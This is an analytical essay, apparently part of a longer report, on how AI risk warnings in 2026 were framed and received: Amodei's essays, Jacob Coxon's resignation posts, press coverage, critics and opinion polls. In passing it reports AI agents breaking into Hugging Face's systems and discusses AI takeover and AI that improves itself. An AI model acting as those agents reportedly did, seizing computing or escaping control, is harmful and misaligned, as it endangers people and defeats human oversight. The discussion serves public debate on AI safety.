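Amodei acknowledges that each of these defences has limits. A company that spends $100 million answering users could save up to about $5 million by switching off its classifiers, so every company has a reason to drop them unless the law requires them. He expects little from the third kind of defence, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccination and treatment. A solutions journalist would approve of his discussing these limits, although much of the evidence that the safeguards work comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees that making misuse difficult and annoying will deter most attackers, but doubts that it will be enough in the long run.

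### The whole essay

Amodei describes dangers ranging from unemployment to extinction, and is less sure than Yudkowsky of the worst ones. He calls the loss of control over AI a real risk but denies that it can be shown from first principles to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully".

Some of his remedies are more specific than others. He wants democracies to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and an observer could check whether governments had adopted this policy. He also supports two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle risk. But he doesn't suggest a rate for the progressive tax he calls for, or say how to establish the international taboo he wants against using AI to impose dictatorship. He rules out stopping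 AI, or even slowing it substantially, as "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on.

Amodei assigns tasks to AI companies, governments and the rich. He asks very little of ordinary readers beyond a general appeal for citizens to "band together to protect themselves". The essay could therefore persuade people that remedies exist without persuading them that they can help.

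About a third of the paragraphs in the five numbered sections come under "Defenses". The share is nearly half for loss of control and about a quarter for biological weapons. The overall share is well above the share of Yudkowsky's op-ed spent on terms, but below what op-ed teachers recommend. Most of the defences against loss of control are things Anthropic already does, such as training Claude on a "constitution", a document of values and principles, and studying the numbers inside the model to find out what it is computing.

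### What the press took from it

Axios, which saw the essay in advance, called it "Anthropic's warning to the world". Its report began with the "real danger" of damage to civilisation and, in the opening sentence, reduced the remedies to "smart, speedy intervention". Quartz wrote that the essay "scans like a threat assessment" and counted 12 uses of the phrase about a country of geniuses. SiliconANGLE (2026) also described much of the essay as a risk assessment, but went on to report the constitution, the monitoring of models and the transparency laws.

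In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) called Amodei's essay a must-read "more for his remedies than his warnings". Kahn pointed out that Amodei had been giving much the same warnings for years, so the remedies were the newer part. But nearly all the remedies Kahn picked out were economic, including taxing the rich, finding new work for employees instead of dismissing them, and the promise by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth. None of these would keep an AI under human control or stop a plague.

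Fortune's summary also left out the uncertainty that Amodei's second rule calls for. Kahn wrote that, according to the essay, AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Amodei had written that it could be as little as one or two years away but might be considerably further off. A summary can drop even carefully stated uncertainty, which is also a reason to doubt that a gentler tone would have protected the writers of 2023 from alarming headlines.

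### Whether the middle ground is in the middle

Mowshowitz thought *The Adolescence of Technology* a good essay in many respects and agreed with Amodei about chips. His main complaint is that Amodei presents himself as the sensible person between two extremes when the evidence doesn't support them equally. Mowshowitz calls this "asymmetric bothsidesism" and thinks it makes people who speak more plainly look unreasonable and removes strong measures from discussion. He was also disappointed that Amodei didn't suggest building the means to slow down later, something employees of AI companies requested six months afterwards in *Pacing the Frontier*.

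He also dislikes the label "autonomy risks", because it sounds much milder than "AIs take over" or "everyone dies". This is a fair criticism of the label, and readers who skim the headings may miss how serious the danger is. But Amodei writes in the same section that an AI might decide to exterminate humanity, and gives several reasons why it could.

Critics also object to how Amodei describes the people he disagrees with. He says the case for near-certain doom assumes that an AI will pursue only one narrow goal, whereas real models have a mixture of humanlike motives. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. Having several goals is no safeguard by itself, but Amodei's evidence about motives still matters if some of them would restrain the AI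 from seeking power.

Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Amodei had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said that unless people had enough evidence that making AI safe wasn't very hard, they should act as though it might be. In the January essay, Amodei makes "much more significant action" depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger than people had at the time.

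Amodei's answer is the third rule. If a law imposes large burdens before most people see the need, they may turn against all AI regulation, and a badly designed law may not make anyone safer. Research on solution aversion partly supports the first point, since people tend to doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy. But the argument works only if the evidence arrives before the damage. When a danger could be irreversible, Stewart's rule is safer but more burdensome than Amodei's, and the choice between them depends on how likely a clear warning is.

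### Remedies that suit the company

Many of Amodei's remedies would also benefit Anthropic. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and transparency laws require its rivals to do things it already does. Kahn noted how often the essay mentions Claude's constitution, which sets Anthropic apart from other companies, and called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a call to action. Quartz similarly thought it read as a positioning statement.

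LaBossiere (2026) made a stronger accusation in *Will AI Kill Us All?* that September, when several company heads were calling for a slowdown. He argued that frightening claims help established companies persuade governments to build "regulatory walls" that rich companies can get past but new competitors can't.

This argument doesn't fit the laws Amodei endorsed in January very well. According to a footnote in his essay, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic but exempt most newcomers. He also suggests a tax that could target AI companies, and lists those companies among the actors who might misuse AI to seize power. Someone writing only to promote Anthropic would probably have left both out. LaBossiere's argument could still apply to other rules, particularly a licence that costs a small company as much as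 a large one.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge that Amodei is self-interested and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he believes is coming. Kahn doesn't call Amodei insincere either, and explains that some of Anthropic's safety work makes its models more reliable, which business customers value. Such remedies can help both the company and the public, so readers can't tell from them what Amodei would recommend if safety and profit conflicted.

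Amodei says people warned him that speaking up for regulation and export controls would hurt Anthropic, but the company's value rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. He offers this as encouragement to other companies. A critic could use the same figure to argue that warning about AI is profitable, although Anthropic's sales and the general enthusiasm for AI are more obvious explanations for the rise.

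The suspicion may matter to readers even if it is unfair. It may be why a real incident worked better than the company heads' warnings on conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, since the incident didn't require them to trust anyone selling AI.

### "Doom trolling"

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that AI companies should either stop their work or stop frightening people. He made this argument in a 2026 New York Times op-ed and summarised it in *Dear AI Companies*. The op-ed followed an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself. Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

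Newport argues that if the companies believe their products may cause widespread harm, their only moral response is to stop at once and use all their resources to stop the other laboratories. If they don't believe it, he says, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to behave like ordinary consumer companies, which explain the benefits of their products, justify the costs and promise not to cause an existential disaster.

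Newport's dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which is Amodei's position. He believes that the danger is real, that others would build the technology anyway, and that Anthropic makes the outcome safer by taking part. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race and 12% without it, a sincere person could decide to stay. But if competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry, and the chance would be only 8% without it, the same person should leave. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Amodei has a large financial interest in the first, so the suspicion behind Newport's dilemma is reasonable.

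The comparison with Ford also fails in one respect. Ford could end the fires in its trucks by recalling them, but if Anthropic withdrew Claude, people would still be exposed to any danger from its competitors' models.

One of Newport's readers compared AI companies instead to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their products were dangerous and worked to conceal it. Most companies that face Newport's choice will probably not shut down. If they accept his argument, they will stop mentioning the danger, and the public will lose a source of information. Newport would not see this as much of a loss, because he thinks companies can build useful AI without moving towards catastrophe. In the fear appeal model, his remedy reduces the fear but not the danger, which is sensible only if he is right that the danger is small.

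He later asked for more than a change of tone. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accused the companies of "bragging" about dangerous tools, welcomed Gary Marcus's call for a boycott, and suggested Congress might act next.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states the first half of the dilemma in its title. The magazine considers AI clearly capable of other catastrophic harms, so its case doesn't depend on extinction, and it asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future. Amodei could answer that the product would exist without him. That is a reply to someone who wants Anthropic to close, but a poor one to someone who wants governments to stop all the companies. There he has to rely on his claims about China and the benefits of AI.

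### From proposals to commitments

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he writes "We must slow the pace" and gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This danger is nearer and more specific than most of those in the January essay, although it falls far short of extinction.

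Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

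Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this "a real reversal". It is at least partly one, since Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable and now hoped to gain an extra year or two. But he still opposes a halt, and in January he had already accepted a "slight moderation" of the pace. He maintains that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

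Amodei had promised in January to support stronger measures if stronger evidence appeared, and he kept that promise, which suggests he was sincere. His rule of waiting for such evidence is less reassuring, because the evidence included an attack on another company's systems. Stewart could reasonably say that he had been worried about this, and that people were lucky the first clear warning did so little damage.

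The commitment to outside evaluators also addresses a weakness in the January defences. Anthropic had been publishing hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei later conceded, in a sentence Ball singles out, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside evaluators working inside the company can look for what the reports omit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also reported that, without such a law, Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier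 before using it for research into more capable ones. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

These commitments changed the headlines. In September, Fortune's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned both the evaluators and the call to slow down in its headline. Two days after the essay appeared, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies supported the call. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) both led with the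 delay. When a company acts on its own warning, reporters can cover the remedy as an event, whereas a proposed law is only one more opinion that has to compete for space with a prediction of disaster.

The commitments also make it harder to dismiss the warnings as publicity, because a delay puts the company at a disadvantage in the race. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is only about a ninth of one of the extra years he had hoped for in September, and the delay binds only one company. Lotz noted that the essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company now has public shareholders who may object to longer delays.

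Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law. He agrees that states should be free to go further than Congress on the most advanced AI, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. But he doubts what Amodei calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic sets a good example and its competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race towards them.

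Amodei also partly answered Newport and Current Affairs when he wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If Anthropic said what evidence would change its mind, and let the embedded evaluators judge whether that evidence had appeared, outsiders could hold it to the promise.

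## Jacob Coxon's resignation: a warning without a remedy

On 8 September 2026, days before Amodei's September essay came out, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Amodei's company, Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei usually follows a danger with a defence against it, but Coxon spent most of his seven short posts on the danger and why the companies accept it. Journalists soon began to argue about whether he should have told people what to do.

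### The seven posts

The posts, which Mathrubhumi printed in full, come to about 340 words. Coxon writes that he spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He expects that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He says that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives express more fear in private than in the press. He writes that many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic have, but think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first.

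Coxon sounds sure of the danger, but his most alarming sentence is about what other people believe. He gives no probability of his own and doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone.

Coxon does name remedies in the sixth post. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made "pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable", and that preventing a global race may require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". But he doesn't say who would impose the ban, how long it would last or what would count as an improvement, and he asks nobody to bring it about. His only request is in the last post, where he asks researchers at AI laboratories whether they will put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", without saying which conditions.

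The sixth post takes up about 15% of the words and the appeal to researchers another 16%. Together they make up nearly a third, close to the share of Amodei's January essay that comes under "Defenses". But Amodei's defences include named laws and working software, while a reader could easily miss that Coxon's posts contain a remedy.

### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to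 find such a plan.

Other colleagues backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues believed, so they could confirm it, but their confirmation wouldn't show that the belief was right. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers Coxon sincere but thinks that people at the laboratories, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

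Hubinger also qualified the estimate, but the qualification was repeated less widely than the number. Queally (2026) quotes Hubinger's explanation that the risk from present models is low, and that the worry is about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

### What Coxon added in interviews

Coxon gave several interviews in the following days. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, so a critic who thinks that frightening talk makes AI companies more valuable could still argue that he stood to gain from his warning.

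He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. According to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies, and CNN that current AI was not yet a threat to civilisation. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly", unless he thinks the race is irresponsible however carefully a company runs it. That seems to be his view, since he expects that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners.

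Coxon also made his remedy clearer in interviews over the next few weeks. He suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to AI that improves itself, and that wider international agreements might follow. Later in the month, he said on Fox News that President Trump could be a great person to make "a good solid deal with China". Most people who saw Coxon's posts probably did not see the interviews.

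### Why this warning spread

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By 10 September they had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Coxon was less senior than several people who had left AI companies with similar warnings, and his argument was much the same as theirs, so neither his seniority nor his argument explains why his posts drew more attention.

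Forlini and Lambert point to the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people a real case of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Lambert adds OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs, which made people outside the industry think perhaps they should care about AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, stresses the backlash against data centres. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, and over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict new ones. People who already resented AI companies had a reason to pass on an insider's accusation.

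Coxon arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted his thread, and Lambert suspects he also asked AI safety groups to amplify the thread. Lambert regards such planning as normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected the result.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade: a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen even to sensible people through a related process called an information cascade. Suppose two people publicly endorse a warning, each on a private hunch. A third person has the opposite hunch but is outnumbered, so they go along. The fourth person sees three endorsements, although only two reflect anyone's own judgement. A true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for either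 side.

There are too few cases to separate these explanations, but *Pacing the Frontier* helps a little. It came out in July, after the break-in and with the data-centre backlash well under way. Its signatories included people more senior than Coxon, and its request was more specific, yet it attracted much less attention. The break-in alone was therefore probably not enough to draw attention to Coxon's warning. The plain talk of death, the warning's coming from one named person and Hubinger's quick reply may also have helped. A specific remedy evidently isn't what makes a warning spread. In the 63-country climate experiment, too, the gloomy message contained no solution but raised willingness to share more than anything else did.

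### What a warner owes the reader

Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, made the best-known case against the posts. A friend who reports on arts and culture had asked her what she thought of the impending AI apocalypse "and what to do about it". Forlini thought everyone should be asking that question, and that Coxon had not answered it. He had suggested no legislation, named no leaders who should step down and identified no project to shut down, so she thought his posts were "more likely to create anxiety than change". She does not mention the temporary ban proposed in the sixth post, but it would probably not have satisfied her, because Coxon did not say who would impose it, when, or what it would cover.

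Two other journalists Forlini quotes wanted evidence of wrongdoing instead. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without giving specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct, and predicted that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed nothing that was not already public. Forlini asks for evidence too, but someone could supply plenty of internal emails and still not know what governments should do.

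The critics have a point about evidence. A reader who sees "Neither company is acting responsibly" will reasonably expect an example. Coxon apparently had none about Anthropic, since he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety. His real complaint was about the race, which can be shown to exist without leaked emails. But he could have used public facts. He mentions the Hugging Face attack only in passing. A photo caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models, which is a more pointed example than any in his posts.

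The demand for a remedy is harder to justify. An engineer who finds a crack in a dam should report its location at once, even with no idea how to repair it, because the people downstream would not want the engineer to wait for a plan. Coxon trained models, which gave him some authority on how fast they were improving and how his colleagues felt about it, but no particular authority on treaties or Senate procedure.

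Other people can propose remedies, and in this case they started quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours, a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. Senator Ted Cruz, who is in a position to vote for a remedy, called the risk "scary as hell". Forlini could have told her friend about any of these proposals, but she mentions only that people on social media were telling others to call their legislators.

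Someone who warns of a danger but leaves the remedy to others loses control over what they propose. The one-sentence statement in 2023 offered no remedy, and reporters supplied Sam Altman's ideas about rules for companies like his own. Lorenz fears terrible policy partly for this reason. Sanders's bill predates the posts, so Coxon brought attention to an existing remedy rather than prompting a new one. Without a good proposal already available, that attention might have been wasted.

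A danger is also no less real when the warning comes without a remedy. Doubting a forecast because it comes with no policy is a mistake, as is doubting it because one dislikes the policy attached. Forlini doesn't dismiss the danger. She calls the subject "an incredibly serious issue" and values Coxon's post for giving other researchers an opening to speak. But if newspapers and readers took warnings seriously only when they came with solutions, they would hear least about unsolved problems. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. If he is right, nobody yet knows the answer to part of the friend's question.

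The size of the audience counts most in Forlini's favour. Coxon could have written to other researchers if he wanted only to persuade them, but he went on television. Of the more than 100 million people he reached, perhaps a few thousand could do the one thing he asked. The journalist Kat Tenbarge, who thinks the whole warning is industry hype, writes in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) that she got "a flood of messages from anxious folks" after reposting a sceptical thread about it. The climate journalist Andy Revkin reposted Coxon's thread in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) and told readers they needed to "dig in on this", which is no easier to act on than Coxon's request.

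The research on fear appeals supports Forlini only up to a point. Frightening messages work better when they also explain that a remedy works, but they do not backfire on average without one. So Coxon probably did not make readers less willing to act, as "more anxiety than change" might suggest. He may well have missed an easy improvement, though. He had a proposal that he was ready to describe to WIRED, and he could have added something like this to his thread:

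> Ask your representatives to back an agreement between the AI companies to stop using AI to build more powerful AI.

With those 20 words, Coxon would have given Forlini's friend an answer and chosen which remedy his readers heard about first. He would have lost some readers who dislike the idea, but he had already mentioned a ban.

Forlini is less convincing when she suggests that a more specific post might already have led to change. She was writing two days after Coxon's post appeared. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had made a more specific request in July, but in September officials in the Trump administration were still resisting any move to rein in AI.

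### Remedies and sceptics in the first reports

If others are to supply the remedy, much depends on what reporters do. Four reports from the first two days show some of the range of coverage. The Associated Press published a short version of its story on 9 September and a longer one the next day. PBS carried the short version as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and the longer one appeared in Fortune as *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). The other two reports are The Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) and Fortune's own *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

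| Report | Remedies reported | Coxon's own remedies | Named expert who doubts the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huamani, 9 September | companies pausing some tests and adding safeguards | no | no |
| Huamani, 10 September | the same, plus Sanders's planned bill and a UN official's call for "cast-iron guarantees" | no | no |
| The Inquirer | the July statement, Sanders's bill, a voluntary slowdown | no | no |
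| Nolan | the July statement, pauses by the companies, a voluntary slowdown, binding rules | no | no |

All four reports include some response to the danger, so they are not pure alarm. But the first describes only what the companies were doing about their own tests, which is a remedy for a much smaller problem. The other three include larger proposals from politicians or industry scientists. Nolan includes the most, among them the view of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories should slow down voluntarily and that binding rules might be needed. None of the reporters examines whether any of these proposals would work, which a solutions journalist would do.

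None of them mentions Coxon's pacing agreements or temporary ban, either. The Inquirer and Nolan both quote his appeal to other researchers. Nolan describes it as a call "to follow his lead", which a reader could take to mean that Coxon wanted them to resign, but he had asked them to consider calling for different conditions. A remedy that gets only half a sentence in the sixth of seven posts is easy to leave out, which is a practical reason to give it more room.

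The treatment of dissent is weaker. The longer AP story mentions unnamed sceptics who see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful, but their objection is about motives. The Inquirer reports the administration's opposition to regulation and the enthusiasm of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, neither of which is an argument that AI won't kill everyone. Nolan comes closest to giving readers an outside view by citing a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Nolan calls the second figure close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger was talking about the next ten years, and the survey question had no time limit, so he is considerably more worried than the comparison suggests.

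Lambert, a sceptic, published his objections on 10 September. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks seriously. He mainly disputes that AI that helps with research will lead to AI that improves itself without limit. Current models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but he thinks they are poor at other things research needs, such as intuition and creativity. People would still have to build the models and decide how to use the computing power. He therefore expects AI to speed up research much less than Coxon's colleagues expect.

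Another dissenter, the journalist Carl Franzen, argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This argument is much weaker than Lambert's objection, because how well a system reaches its goals doesn't determine what those goals are. Franzen also expects people to have other powerful AIs on their side, and worries more about humans using AI to hurt one another. Quoting either Franzen or Lambert would have shown readers that informed people disagree, and quoting Lambert would also have explained what they disagree about.

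These are only four reports, written on short deadlines. TIME, which had a week, billed its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), as an account of the industry's growing alarm and "the struggle to turn warnings into action".

### Critics of the coverage

By late September, the coverage itself was drawing criticism. In the Irish Times column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) was critical of media coverage that, in the subtitle's words, "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". This places the responsibility on journalists, whereas Forlini had placed it on Coxon. The headline also suggests that, besides lacking a remedy, readers did not know whether the danger was real. The early reports had done little to help them judge.

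Karl Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) is far harsher. Bode accuses the press of using "baseless CEO comments" and the "vibes" of a man who had been at Anthropic for four months to tell the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He thinks such stories let companies exaggerate what their products can do and let news outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful.

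The four early reports support part of this charge, since none includes an expert who disputes the danger. But Bode attacks a claim Coxon did not make. Coxon wrote about systems that can hack and acquire power, neither of which requires awareness. Bode also leaves out Coxon's years at OpenAI when he mocks the four months. He says Coxon spoke up after making "a small fortune", but doesn't mention the Anthropic shares Coxon gave up. Bode's claim that nobody was really slowing down was fair on 24 September, but two months later Anthropic delayed a training run.

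*AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, an October advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli in the Columbia Journalism Review, is about the words used to describe AI. She compares the AI agents in the summer's incidents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because they had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli thinks that describing AI in human terms takes attention away from the people who designed it. She cites guidance from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and that reporters should instead cover a system's function, performance, makers and likely effects on people.

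This advice is useful because readers who blame the company for an incident will want different remedies from readers who blame the model. But changing the words may not change many opinions, since Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language about AI made little difference to readers. The comparison with a child also makes the incident sound smaller than it was. Navaroli quotes no guidance that reporters should find out what anyone could do about the problem.

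Michael Lind does offer a remedy in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). He argues that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI, and that AI doesn't need its own regulator because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, defence or commerce. He is also sceptical of self-regulation, since most of the industries where it has worked could do the public little harm. Covid killed millions of people, so the headline's comparison makes sense only as a complaint about hasty measures. The subtitle, "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", suggests he means it that way.

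Lind cites both Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, in support of existing law. But the passage he quotes from Khan ends with a call to pursue "any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", so she isn't arguing for relying on existing law alone. Lind's remedy also depends on his view of the danger. Courts can punish a company for a defective product after it has hurt people, and the prospect of punishment makes other companies more careful. But if Hubinger is right about the danger, the courts themselves might not survive the harm.

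### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, a month after Coxon's posts, Yoshua Bengio made the same people a much more definite request. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories. Bengio helped pioneer the technique behind modern AI, and had signed both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement in 2023.

Coxon had left, but in his posts he asked others only to call for different conditions. Bengio's request is easier to check, because a researcher either resigns or stays. Each researcher can also act on it alone, without waiting for Congress or China.

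It is less clear whether resigning would reduce the danger. A laboratory that lost many of its best researchers would probably slow down, and people who have left can speak more freely. But the most safety-minded researchers are also the most likely to object when a company wants to skip a test. If only they resign, the company may carry on at nearly the same speed with fewer people to object. Hubinger thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and he was still at Anthropic when he wrote that. Staff who reason as he does may agree with Bengio about the danger but believe that leaving would increase it.

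## What the public believed, wanted and did after the warnings of 2026

Coxon and Bengio both addressed researchers at AI companies, but most people who heard them had no such job to leave. By the end of September 2026, several pollsters had asked Americans what they thought of the danger and what they wanted done about it. The share who seemed worried about extinction depended heavily on what the pollsters asked.

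### From 16% to 73%

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, the week after Coxon's posts. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63% that news reports rounded up to about two-thirds. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, added that 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline overstates the poll's findings, since someone can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

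*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, reported a still higher figure, with 38% of respondents very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Two earlier polls gave much lower numbers. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people could pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 16% picked AI.

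| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 citizens | up to three most likely causes of human extinction | 16% chose AI |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults | how great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
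| Quinnipiac University | published 30 September 2026; adults | concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

The polls in the table asked different questions, so the apparent more than fourfold rise in fear over 13 months need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Someone who put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, might have picked nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic rather than AI in August 2025. Those were the three most popular answers. They would have told Jain's pollsters that extinction was unlikely. They could still have told Public First that the risk was moderate, since 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, and told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

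The word "concerned" is ambiguous too. Some people take it to mean how much they worry, given how likely they think the event is, and others how bad the event would be. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. Evidently, naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned.

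Smaller changes to the poll questions had less effect. YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and 46% said they were concerned. Critics thought the earlier question had suggested the idea to people. YouGov then ran a second poll that left out that introduction, let people say that such an end was impossible, and listed eight other possible causes. The share who said they were concerned was again 46%.

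### The same question since 2023

The fairest comparison over time therefore uses the same question. Pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023. It was 43% that November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The best baseline for 2025 comes from YouGov (2025), which found 37% in March and 43% in June. The June poll surveyed 1,112 citizens and had a margin of error of about four points.

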